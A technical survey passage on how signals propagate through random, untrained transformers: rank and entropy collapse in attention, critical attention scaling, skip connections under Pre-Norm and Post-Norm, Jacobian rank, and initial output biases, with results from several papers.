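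The repeated eigenvalues have been interpreted as a sign of weaker inductive biases than in convolutional networks. However, a matrix can have few distinct eigenvalues that are very far apart, and their spread depends on $A$.

### What determines A

The derivation does not use attention, so a recurrent network in front of the same last layer would give the same formula with a different $A$. Attention matters because it changes how similar the token vectors $h_t$ are to one another.

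The eigenvalues of $A$ also depend on the probe. With the default all-zero image, the tokens differ only in the position information that the network adds to them, and without that information $A$ would have a single nonzero eigenvalue.

Suppose that all token vectors have length 1 and that every pair has cosine similarity $\rho$. Without biases, $A$ is proportional to $(1-\rho)I + \rho\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. This matrix has 1 on the diagonal and $\rho$ everywhere else, the same form as for a fully connected layer, but with one row per token. For 64 tokens, its eigenvalues are $1 + 63\rho$ once and $1-\rho$ 63 times. With four pixels per patch and $\rho = 0.5$, the image matrix has, up to scale, the eigenvalue 32.5 four times and the eigenvalue 0.5 the other 252 times. At $\rho = 1$ only four eigenvalues are nonzero, and every image the network produces is a single patch repeated 64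 times.

### How attention mixes tokens

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token vector $x_t$ by multiplying it by three random matrices: a query $W_Q x_t$, a key $W_K x_t$ and a value $W_V x_t$. The score of token $s$ for token $t$ is the inner product of $t$'s query and $s$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the new vector is a weighted average of the values:

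$$P_{ts} = \frac{e^{a_{ts}}}{\sum_u e^{a_{tu}}}, \qquad x_t^{\text{new}} = \sum_s P_{ts}\, W_V x_s .$$

The weights in each row of $P$ are positive and add up to 1. If the scores are all close to zero, every weight is close to $1/T$ and every token receives nearly the same average, so the layer removes most of the differences between tokens. This is called rank collapse because a matrix whose rows are all identical has rank one.

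Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how quickly this happens in a network made only of attention layers, without skip connections or MLPs. Each token vector is the sum of a shared part and a difference, $x_t = m + r_t$. The attention score of token $s$ for token $t$ then splits into a part that is the same for every $s$, a part that is the same for every $t$, and a product of $r_t$ and $r_s$. The softmax cancels the first part, and the second affects all rows of $P$ equally. Only the product makes the rows differ, so if the differences between tokens have size $r$, the rows differ by about $r^2$. The layer multiplies this variation in the weights by the differences between tokens, which leaves new differences of about $r^3$.

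Repeating this over $L$ layers gives the bound

$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L},$$

where $c$ grows with the size of the weights and the number of attention heads. With $c = 1$ and a starting difference of 0.9, the bound falls to 0.73, 0.39, 0.058 and 0.0002 over four layers. If every layer instead shrank the difference by the same factor as the first, 0.39 would be left after four. Dong and colleagues call the faster decline doubly exponential, because the depth appears in the exponent of an exponent.

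The bound is useful only when $c\,r_0^2$ is below 1. If the starting difference is 1.1, the bound exceeds 2,000 after four layers, which is too large to rule anything out. In experiments, collapse occurred far more widely than the bound guarantees. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and fed them 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The tokens collapsed within a few layers, both before and after training. Keeping the MLPs did not seem to help, but in the trained models the MLPs received inputs very unlike those they were trained on, so the test is not a fair measure of their effect.

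Dong and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment. They trained a single attention layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, one step at a time, and then applied it repeatedly to its own output. Without an MLP or a skip connection, the two points drifted together instead of following their arcs.

### The kernel of an attention layer

Dong and colleagues bound the collapse for any weights of limited size. For random weights, one can calculate the average similarity itself. The kernel $K_{su}(x,x')$ is the one for convolutional networks, with tokens $s$ and $u$ in place of positions. The value weights are independent of the queries and keys, so we can average over them first, which leaves

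$$K_{ab}(x,x') \;\to\; \sum_{s,u} \mathbb{E}\big[P_{as}(x)\,P_{bu}(x')\big]\; K_{su}(x,x')$$

up to a constant. Setting $x' = x$ gives the token similarities that enter $A$.

*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proved that wide attention layers have this kernel, but that a single attention head does not become Gaussian as its width grows. All its output coordinates use the same random matrix $P$, which has only $T$ rows and columns however wide the network is, so $P$ stays random. The output behaves like a Gaussian with random variance. Real transformers add up the results of several heads with separate weights, and the paper shows that the output becomes a Gaussian process as the number of heads grows. In their simulation at a width of 1,000, the output of one head was visibly non-Gaussian, while the output of 100 heads was close to Gaussian.

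One variant of the layer helps to explain why tokens collapse. Dividing the attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$ makes them shrink to zero in a wide network, because the queries and keys are independent. All attention weights then become $1/T$, and the kernel becomes that of global average pooling.

Without the softmax, the weights are the raw scores, and $\mathbb{E}[P_{as}P_{bu}]$ is proportional to $K_{ab}K_{su}$. The sum then multiplies every $K_{ab}$ by the same number, so the cosine similarities between tokens do not change. The collapse therefore comes from the softmax, which makes all the weights positive. ReLU similarly makes inputs more alike because its outputs have a positive mean.

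Hron and colleagues also used attention kernels to classify CIFAR-10 images by adding one attention layer to a stack of convolutional layers. The best of the resulting Gaussian processes reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for global average pooling and 65.5% for a flattened readout. But the attention weights in that kernel depend on the distance between pixels, not their content, so the layer acts as a fixed blur. Simple averaging over nearby pixels reached 80.4%. These results therefore provide little evidence about the value of attention that responds to content.

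### Random scores as random energies

The average of $P_{as}P_{bu}$ has no closed form for the softmax. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate it in the limit of very long sequences by treating attention as a problem in statistical physics.

Let $q$ be the average squared length of a token vector, divided by its number of coordinates, and let $p$ be the average inner product of two different tokens, divided by the same number, so that $\rho = p/q$. For random queries and keys, the scores in one row of the attention matrix are Gaussian. Each has variance $\sigma_a^2 q^2$, and any two have covariance $\sigma_a^2 qp$, where $\sigma_a$ depends on the size of the query and key weights. Scores of this kind consist of a random number that is common to the whole row, which the softmax cancels, plus independent numbers with variance

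$$s^2 = \sigma_a^2\, q(q-p).$$

A row of attention weights therefore has the same form as the state probabilities in the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981. In that model, a system has a huge number of possible states with random energies, and the probability of each state is an exponential of its energy divided by the sum of all such exponentials. The tokens correspond to the states.

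The model has two phases. About $T e^{-a^2/2s^2}$ tokens have a score near $a$, and each adds $e^a$ to the sum in the softmax. Higher scores add more but are rarer, and the total contribution is largest at $a = s^2$. About $T e^{-s^2/2}$ tokens have scores near $s^2$. When $s^2 < 2\log T$, many tokens have such scores and share the attention. When $s^2 > 2\log T$, no token is likely to score that high, and the few highest scores dominate the sum.

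Giorlandino and Goldt write $\sigma_a = \beta\sqrt{\log T}$, so that the boundary does not depend on the length of the sequence. Putting this into $s^2 = 2\log T$ gives the critical query and key scale

$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}}.$$

They measure how concentrated attention is by $Y$, the expected sum of the squared weights in a row of the attention matrix, which is $1/T$ when a token attends equally to all $T$ tokens and 1 when it attends to only one. Using the replica method, a heuristic from physics, they find that as sequences grow longer, $Y$ tends to 0 below the critical scale $\beta_c$ and to $1 - \beta_c/\beta$ at scales $\beta$ above it.

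The similarity update follows in two steps. The average inner product of the new vectors of tokens $t$ and $t'$ is $p + (q-p)\sum_s P_{ts}P_{t's}$. For $t = t'$ the sum is $Y$. For different tokens it vanishes in long sequences, because two tokens rarely favour the same few others. The new squared length is therefore $p + (q-p)Y$, while the inner product stays at $p$, and dividing one by the other gives

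$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)\,Y + \rho}.$$

For $q = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the critical scale is $\sqrt{2/0.5} = 2$. At a scale of 4, $Y = 1 - 2/4 = 0.5$ and the new similarity is $0.5/(0.25 + 0.5) \approx 0.67$. At a scale of 1, $Y = 0$ and the new similarity is 1, so a single layer makes all the tokens identical.

A large scale delays collapse in a deep network without skip connections, but doesn't prevent it. As the tokens become more alike, $q-p$ shrinks and the critical scale rises. Suppose layer normalisation, which rescales every token vector to the same length, restores $q = 1$ after each layer. At a scale of 4, the similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.84 and 0.98 over the first three layers. By then the critical scale is about 9, and the fourth layer makes the tokens identical. Doubling the scale to 8 delays this to the eighth layer.

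### Two ways to fail

Above the critical scale, each token attends to only a few others, and the random weights determine which ones. Giorlandino and Goldt call this entropy collapse because the attention weights have low entropy. Skip connections can counteract rank collapse but not entropy collapse, so the usable region combines small query and key weights with skip connections that are strong enough for the network's depth.

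Giorlandino and Goldt draw this as a trainability diagram for a 60-layer version of BERT. Its axes are the query and key scale and the strength of the attention layers' skip connections, and rank collapse, entropy collapse and successful training each occupy a region. The boundary for entropy collapse is at a query and key scale of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, the critical scale of the first layer, where the tokens are still almost orthogonal.

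They then trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, with the task of filling in hidden words:

| Query and key scale | Skip strength | Layers | Predicted outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 60 | rank collapse | failed |
| 0.02 | 1.5 and 2.0 | 60 | trainable | trained |
| 1.8 | 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 | 12 | entropy collapse | failed |

The runs at a scale of 1.8 used only 12 layers so that rank collapse could not explain their failure. All the outcomes match the theory, but the test covers only one dataset, one pass through the data and two values of the scale. The boundary for entropy collapse also depends on the training procedure. In a separate experiment with one-layer models, a smaller learning rate partly repaired the collapse.

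The scale of 0.02 is the default for this model in Hugging Face, a popular software library. For a sequence of 512 tokens, it gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so most attention weights are within a few per cent of $1/512$. A standard BERT therefore starts out averaging its tokens almost uniformly. The risk in such a model is rank collapse, since entropy collapse would require far larger initial weights.

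The transition is less sharp in real sequences than in the limit. Simulations of one layer with 1,024 tokens followed the predicted pattern except near the boundary. Giorlandino and Goldt expect the change to begin at about half the critical scale, where the sum in the softmax stops having Gaussian fluctuations. By a rough calculation, a token in a sequence of 1,024 already spreads its attention over only a few dozen others at that point.

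The theory also assumes that every token can attend to every other. Language models that generate text from left to right let each token attend only to itself and earlier ones, so the earliest tokens have few tokens to average over. Giorlandino and Goldt measured a random 50-layer model of this type on sequences of about 200 tokens. The last 50 tokens followed the theory closely but the first 50 did not, so in such models collapse sets in late in the sequence.

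### Long sequences

When the scale of the attention scores is fixed, attention spreads more thinly over the tokens as the sequence gets longer. Designers of models for long texts therefore multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the sequence length $n$. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, asked how fast this factor has to grow.

Their model has no random weights. The query, key and value of a token are all the token vector itself, scaled to length 1, so each token has score 1 for itself and score $\rho$ for every other token. Multiply the scores by $\gamma \log n$. In the softmax, the token itself then contributes $n^\gamma$ and the $n-1$ others together contribute about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. The two are equal when $\gamma = 1/(1-\rho)$. For long sequences, the similarity after one layer without a skip connection is

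$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \gamma < 1/(1-\rho), \\[2pt] \dfrac{4\rho}{1+3\rho} & \text{if } \gamma = 1/(1-\rho), \\[4pt] \rho & \text{if } \gamma > 1/(1-\rho). \end{cases}$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ the critical value of $\gamma$ is 2, and the results below, at and above it are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. At the critical value, each new vector is the sum of half the token and half the average of all tokens. Its squared length is $(1+3\rho)/4$, and the inner product of two such vectors is still $\rho$. Dividing the inner product by the squared length gives the middle formula. Above the critical value, each token attends only to itself, so the layer leaves the tokens unchanged.

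Exactly equal angles between tokens are an idealisation, but Chen and colleagues prove that the $\log n$ rule still holds when the angles vary within limits. In simulations with low-dimensional vectors, the sharp transition widened into a range in which some pairs of tokens moved closer together and others stayed apart.

Giorlandino and Goldt's critical scores grow only like $\sqrt{\log n}$, because the highest of $n$ random Gaussian scores itself grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$ and the factor only has to supply the other $\sqrt{\log n}$. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a token's score for itself exceeds the others by a fixed amount, $1-\rho$, however long the sequence is, so the factor has to grow like $\log n$ to offset the number of other tokens. Going from a thousand to a million tokens requires scores 1.4 times as large under the square-root rule and twice as large under the logarithmic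 rule. The square-root rule describes a transformer at initialisation, when queries and keys are independent. The logarithmic rule is a better guide if training has taught tokens to attend to similar tokens, though real attention patterns are more varied than either model.

Chen and colleagues point out that the practical methods Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT already multiply the scores by a factor proportional to $\log n$. They say their result also justifies YaRN, but they list its factor as $(\log n)^2$, which would eventually switch attention off in their own model. A small constant in front could delay this until sequences are longer than any in use.

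### Clusters

These theories describe the tokens of a sequence by a single average similarity, but tokens can also gather into several groups. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) reviews work that treats tokens as particles on a sphere that attract one another as they pass through the layers. When the token vectors have three or more dimensions, the particles end up at a single point from almost every starting position. If the attention scale is large, however, they first form several clusters, which can last for a time that grows exponentially with the scale. The tokens may therefore still be in several clusters at the last layer of a network of limited depth.

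Tokens also show signs of clustering in trained models. Rigollet reproduces measurements from ALBERT in which the similarities between tokens move towards 1 from layer to layer. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and found that the most common similarity between tokens was 1 in both layers they examined, the 12th and 24th.

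The matrix $A$ distinguishes clusters from a uniform partial collapse, even when the average similarity between tokens is the same. Suppose that 64 tokens of length 1 form two tight clusters of 32, at right angles to each other. The average similarity between different tokens is then 0.49, and $A$ has the eigenvalue 32 twice, with all the others zero. If every pair instead had a similarity of 0.49, the eigenvalue 32 would occur once and the other 63 would be 0.51. For an image with four pixels per patch, the clustered network can produce only 8 of the 256 output directions, while the uniformly collapsed network can produce all of them.

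## Skip connections and normalisation: how much variety survives in a deep network

Adding layers makes a network's representations of different inputs more alike, and attention does the same to the tokens in a sequence. Transformers can work with dozens of layers because skip connections add each block's input to its output, so differences removed within one block still reach the next.

### The arithmetic of a skip

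The vector that runs along the skips is the residual stream, and the part that a block computes and adds to it is the branch. Take the feedforward branch of a transformer, $W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$, with ReLU as $\phi$. The weights in $W_2$ have mean zero and are independent of everything before them, so products of stream and branch average to zero, and the inner products of the two parts add. If both parts have length 1, two inputs with similarity $\rho$ leave the block with similarity

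$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \frac{\rho + C(\rho)}{2},$$

where $C$ is the map of a plain ReLU layer. Orthogonal inputs go to 0.159, half the 0.318 of a plain layer.

A skip connection helps far more against attention. Suppose $T$ orthogonal tokens of length 1 attend uniformly to one another. Their average has squared length $1/T$, and without a skip all the tokens become identical, with similarity 1. With a skip, each token has squared length $1 + 1/T$ and any two tokens have inner product $1/T$, provided the random value matrix makes the average orthogonal to the original tokens without changing its length. Their similarity is then $1/(T+1)$, or about 0.002 for 512 tokens.

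The effect of many blocks depends on where the network applies layer normalisation. The original transformer used Post-Norm, $h \leftarrow \text{Norm}(h + f(h))$. Most current language models use Pre-Norm, $h \leftarrow h + f(\text{Norm}(h))$, which normalises only the branch's input. Under Post-Norm the branch stays as large as the stream, whereas under Pre-Norm the stream keeps growing, and after $l$ blocks the next branch contributes only $1/(l+2)$ of its squared length. The table tracks two orthogonal inputs through wide ReLU networks with branches of length 1.

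| Blocks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layers, no skip | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Skip, Post-Norm | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Skip, Pre-Norm | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Adding a skip connection to a Post-Norm network roughly halves its effective depth. With Pre-Norm, the similarity grows with the logarithm of the depth and would reach only about 0.89 after a million blocks. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate that token similarity in full transformers with attention also reaches 1 much later with Pre-Norm than with Post-Norm.

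### The rank of the Jacobian

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, measures variety differently, by the rank of the input-output Jacobian. This matrix holds the derivative of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate, so it describes how small changes in the input affect the output. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are divided by their sum. For example, four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and the values 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9.

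The input-gradient matrix can't be used to detect this loss of directions, because it is an average over random networks and each network loses different ones. In a plain fully connected ReLU network, the matrix stays isotropic at any depth.

Every matrix multiplication and every ReLU lowers the effective rank a little, and the losses compound. With a skip connection, the Jacobian of a block is the identity plus the Jacobian of the branch. For example, a network might have ten blocks and two coordinates, with each branch passing on the first coordinate unchanged and erasing the second. Without skips, the second coordinate is lost after one block. With skips, each block doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so ten blocks multiply them by 1,024 and 1, and the effective rank is 1.01. If the branches are a tenth as strong, the factors are 2.59 and 1, and the effective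 rank is 1.81 out of a possible 2.

So a skip protects the rank only as long as the branch is weak beside it. Everett calls the relative size of the two the branch-to-skip ratio. If $\lambda$ multiplies the branch, $s$ is the scale of its random weights and $M$ is the number of its weight matrices, the ratio is proportional to

$$r = \lambda s^M,$$

divided by the current scale of the stream under Pre-Norm. ReLU networks with the same $r$ and the same underlying random draws compute the same function at initialisation. Halving the weights of a two-matrix branch is therefore the same as multiplying its output by a quarter.

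Post-Norm rescales the residual stream after every block, which keeps the ratio of branch to skip constant. Each block therefore destroys as much variety as the one before, and the rank collapses. Under Pre-Norm, the stream grows like the square root of the depth. Everett measured it at about 14.5 times its original scale after 384 blocks, so the last branches were very weak relative to the skip, and the rank levelled off.

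The directions that normalisation removes from the Jacobian explain little of the rank collapse under Post-Norm. Normalising a vector makes the output insensitive to the vector's length, which removes one direction, and under Post-Norm every gradient passes through this step. But the rank still collapsed when Everett treated the scale factor as a constant in computing derivatives, so that normalisation rescaled the stream without removing any directions. The removed directions accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank. A ReLU network without normalisation also lost rank at the same rate as Post-Norm, since its ratio is constant too.

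The branch Jacobians of different blocks are nearly independent at initialisation, so their sum grows like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of the number of blocks $L$. The rank therefore depends on the product $r\sqrt{L}$ and starts to fall when this product is about 1. This argument is heuristic and assumes that the ratio $r$ is small, but the measured exponents are close to the predicted one half.

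### Which networks train

Everett then trained such networks on CIFAR-10, with a width of 256, between 12 and 384 blocks, and a range of learning rates. Under Pre-Norm, the initial effective rank stayed above a fifth of the width, and every network trained successfully. Under Post-Norm, accuracy fell towards 10%, the level of random guessing, wherever the initial rank had dropped to 1–2% of the width. The table gives the highest learning rate tried at which a network reached 40% accuracy.

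| Network | 12 blocks | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm, all weight scales | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Post-Norm, $s = 0.5$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Post-Norm, $s = 1$ | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | none | none |
| Post-Norm, $s = 2$ | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | none | none | none |

As networks get deeper, the usable learning rates shrink well before accuracy drops. With $s = 0.5$, the best accuracy was at least 50% at every depth, but the deepest network needed a learning rate about 300 times smaller than the shallowest did.

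This test checks whether a network trains at all. It can't show whether extra rank makes a trained network better, because shallow networks already do about as well as deep ones on this task.

### Two matrices and a wide middle

Everett's calculations show how the second weight matrix in a transformer's feedforward branch preserves variety in the representations. If the branch had only one matrix and added $\phi(Wh)$ directly to the stream, the positive mean of ReLU would push the stream along the all-ones direction in every block. The mean outputs of any two blocks would have a cosine similarity of $1/\pi \approx 0.318$ (Everett measured 0.320). After 100 blocks with mean outputs of length 1, the shared parts would add up to a length of about 56, and the unrelated parts, which grow like a random walk, to about 8. In the one-matrix network, nearly all the energy of the representations lay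 in one direction by block 512. A second random matrix turns each block's all-ones part in a new direction, so the similarity between blocks falls to zero and the effective rank of the representations stays near half the width.

With Pre-Norm, the single-matrix network trained on CIFAR-10 to within a point of the two-matrix network at every depth up to 1,000, even though its representations had collapsed to an effective rank of about 2 at initialisation. In these experiments, only the rank of the Jacobian, not that of the representations, predicted training failure.

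The first matrix also widens the vector, usually by a factor of four. ReLU has a zero derivative for half of the hidden units, so only half the rows of the first matrix contribute to the branch Jacobian. With a stream of width 256 and 256 hidden units, about 128 rows contribute, and the branch can respond to at most about 128 directions. Full rank requires at least 512 hidden units. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the units has a nonzero derivative, the hidden layer must be at least $1/p$ times as wide as the stream, which is 2 for ReLU. Exactly at this threshold, the branch responds very weakly to some directions. At a widening of four, the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, where $W$ contains the contributing rows, suitably scaled, range from 0.09 to 2.9, so the branch responds to every direction. For GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU, the threshold is only approximate, at about 2.2 and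 2.6 respectively.

### The price of strong skips

Multiplying out the Jacobian of two blocks gives $(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$. Each term is a path that takes either the skip or the branch at each block, so 48 blocks have $2^{48}$ paths. A path through $k$ branches has size proportional to $r^k, so a small ratio $r$ shrinks paths through many branches the most. In Everett's 48-block Pre-Norm network, the paths through three branches together contributed the most when the branches were unscaled. When the branches were scaled by $1/\sqrt{L}$, the path through no branches contributed the most.

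A network dominated by short paths behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks whose outputs add up, so its layers tend to build little on one another. This is the drawback of using skip connections to preserve rank. Trained language models show signs of it, as *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that their loss falls with depth at the rate that averaging over an ensemble would give. Everett points to synthetic reasoning tasks on which deeper transformers outperform wider ones, so the drawback probably depends on the task. Path length also only loosely predicts what a network learns, because transformers that start from small weights, and hence short paths, have learned compositional solutions where others memorised.

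Scaling the branch by $1/\sqrt{L}$ holds $r\sqrt{L}$ constant, so neither the initial rank nor the similarity between inputs depends on depth. If the branches are otherwise as strong as the skip and the stream is normalised, two orthogonal inputs end with a similarity of about 0.25 whether the network has a hundred blocks or ten thousand. Theorists also recommend this scaling because it keeps gradients stable and stops tokens from collapsing. Yet Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and several other large models leave the branch unscaled. Everett takes this as a hint that strong branches help in practice. Pre-Norm already weakens the later branches, which reduces the need for an explicit factor.

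Learning-rate transfer, the ability to tune a learning rate on a shallow model and reuse it on a deep one, has complicated the advice on branch scaling. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that branches scaled by $1/L$ transfer well and reach a lower loss than unscaled ones. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) explains that $1/\sqrt{L}$ suits branches with a single weight matrix, but in GPT-2-style models, whose branches have more, the best learning rate shifted with depth. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) cites an argument that only $1/L$ allows both stable training and full feature learning at infinite depth. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), however, found the same best learning rate whatever the scaling,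 which would make the scaling factor optional with the optimiser it used.

If each residual branch is scaled by $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks, the random branches of a very deep network barely change their input before training. Two orthogonal inputs have a similarity of only about $0.318/L$ after the last block. The network's initial structure therefore comes from its first and last layers.

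### Transformers of unlimited depth

With the $1/\sqrt{L}$ factor, a token's path approaches a continuous random motion as the number of layers $L$ grows. The same random matrices act on all tokens, so their motions are correlated. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit for attention layers with fixed queries and keys and random value matrices drawn anew in each layer, where normalisation keeps each token on a sphere. In earlier models with the same weights in every layer, all tokens typically converged to one point. With random value matrices, two tokens end either at the same point or at opposite points, depending on the sharpness of the attention, the dimension and chance. Tokens at opposite points remain distinct but lie on a single line through the sphere's centre.

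Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, also redraw the queries and keys in every layer and head. One might expect so much randomness to prevent clustering, but it doesn't. Let $u$ be the squared length of the average token, which is $1/T$ for orthogonal tokens and 1 after complete collapse. If attention is nearly uniform and all tokens start at acute angles to one another, $u$ follows the logistic equation

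$$\frac{du}{dt} = u(1-u).$$

The simple skip calculation has the same form. One Post-Norm attention block turns $u$ into $2u/(1+u)$, which doubles the ratio $u/(1-u)$. For 512 orthogonal tokens this ratio starts at $1/511$ and passes 1 after nine blocks, so the tokens collapse very little over the first few blocks and then quickly.

How far tokens collapse in a real network depends on the scaling. For a single head with a factor of $1/\sqrt{L}$, the whole network covers one unit of time, in which $u/(1-u)$ grows only by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$. Collapsing 512 nearly orthogonal tokens would take more than six units.

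Koubbi and colleagues also identify a regime in which tokens hardly move for a time proportional to the dimension. It requires extremely sharp attention, where each token attends to very few others. But Giorlandino and Goldt found that transformers fail to train above the critical attention scale, so this way of preserving variety is unlikely to be practical.

Feedforward blocks can synchronise tokens without attention. In *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models*, Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues (2026) switched attention off and sent 64 tokens in four dimensions through 2,000 random blocks. The tokens gathered at one point with ReLU, and at two opposite points with tanh and no biases. Without biases, their synchronisation rate for ReLU shrinks like one over the dimension, so this effect alone would be very slow at the widths of real models. According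 to *Random Quadratic Form with random forcing* (2026), feedforward layers can also hold tokens in temporary clusters when the biases vary less than the weights.

### Post-Norm collapse in training

These limits describe untrained networks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, followed 48-layer language models from initialisation into training. They confirmed that near-uniform attention causes most of the initial rise in token similarity, since most of the rise disappeared when they subtracted the uniform part from the attention weights. The relative strength of attention is constant across layers under Post-Norm and falls like one over the layer number under Pre-Norm. The feedforward blocks slightly reduced the similarity, unlike the ReLU blocks discussed above. These blocks used SwiGLU, which multiplies the activation by a second random output with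 mean zero and so removes the positive mean.

During training, a second effect dominates. Post-Norm divides the gradient by the stream's length before normalisation, and training increases that length once the tokens are alike. In a run with a learning rate of 0.0008, token similarity and loss jumped at about step 2,644. Within ten steps, gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, which left little to push the tokens apart again. In other collapsed runs, the loss stayed close to that of a model that predicts each word at its overall frequency. Pre-Norm avoids this shrinking of the gradient because the gradient along the skip connection never passes through the normalisation.

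The same Post-Norm model trained stably for 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006. Its initial geometry made collapse possible, but whether it collapsed depended on the learning rate. Wang and colleagues do not know what triggers the jump at a particular step.

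## A single random network compared with the average over many

Training starts from one draw of the weights, determined by a random seed, and the matrices of that draw can look quite different from the averages derived so far. A language model, for example, predicts the token with the highest score, or logit. Swapping the output weights of two tokens gives an equally likely network, so no token has an advantage when averaged over seeds, but the network from an individual seed can strongly favour some tokens.

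### The part of the output that all inputs share

Suppose that the feature vectors of unrelated inputs have length 1 and cosine similarity $\rho$. Each is then the sum of a part $m$ common to all inputs, with squared length $\rho$, and an individual part $r(x)$ with squared length $1-\rho$. A linear last layer with weight vectors $w_k$ of variance 1 gives the outputs

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot m + w_k \cdot r(x).$$

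The term $w_k \cdot m$ has variance $\rho$ across seeds, but within one network it shifts output $k$ up or down by the same amount for every input.

With ten outputs and $\rho = 0.5$, the output second-moment matrix averaged over seeds is the identity. For a single network, averaged only over inputs, the matrix typically has one eigenvalue near 5.5 and nine near 0.5, provided the parts of the outputs specific to each input spread over many directions. The eigenvector with the large eigenvalue differs from seed to seed.

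Widening the network does not remove the bonus, because $\rho$ depends on the activation function and the depth. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, derive the consequences for classifiers of infinite width. They measure the effect by the variance of an output's centre across seeds, divided by the variance of the output across inputs. In the notation above this ratio is $\gamma = \rho/(1-\rho)$. With two classes, one class receives the share $\Phi(\sqrt{\gamma}\,Z)$ of the inputs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the seed determines the standard normal number $Z$. For Gaussian data, whose points are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, the ReLU recursion from the section on depth supplies $\rho$:

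| Hidden ReLU layers | $\rho$ | $\gamma$ | Chance that one class gets over 90% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 18 | 76% |

The average share over seeds is one half in every row. Activation functions whose mean output is zero, such as tanh on centred data, give no such bias at any depth. Max pooling and uncentred inputs, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, strengthen the bias. When Francazi and colleagues gave photographs of cats and dogs to untrained two-layer convolutional networks, those with tanh and average pooling mostly split the images evenly. Most of those with ReLU and max pooling put nearly all the images in one class.

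On balanced data, a two-class network that assigns 90% of inputs to one class can be at most 60% accurate, so training has to remove the imbalance. In the experiments, removing it took longer the larger $\gamma$ was.

The position of normalisation layers also matters. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Where You Place the Norm Matters* that networks start out neutral if they normalise after the ReLU, but preserve or amplify the bias if they normalise before it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean over neurons, and this subtraction removes the positive mean of the ReLU outputs but has no effect on pre-activations that already average to zero. The paper extends its results to RMSNorm, which only rescales, by arguing that the mean vanishes at initialisation. This is true before the ReLU, but after it the mean is positive, and rescaling leaves the similarities between inputs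 unchanged.

### Favourite tokens in untrained language models

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li and colleagues gave random token sequences to untrained language models and recorded the predicted next token. They tested a GPT-2-style model with 12 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 on 2,000 sequences. Its most frequent prediction appeared 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in a uniform random sample of the same size. The most frequent token in such a sample usually appears twice, so the ratio corresponds to about 117 sequences, or nearly 6%. This is about 3,000 times an even share of one in 50,000.

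The next experiment varied the model, the sequence length and the seed, with 10,000 sequences per run. The embedding and output layers stayed the same across seeds, so only the weights between them differed. The table gives the share of sequences that received the top token, for seeds 42 and 43.

| Untrained model | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 12 layers | 2.60%, 3.00% | 4.85%, 5.25% | 5.20%, 6.75% |
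| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion weights | 3.95%, 5.20% | 6.20%, 7.45% | 6.35%, 10.20% |
| LLaMA style, 12 layers | 0.06%, 0.09% | 0.06%, 0.06% | 0.07%, 0.07% |

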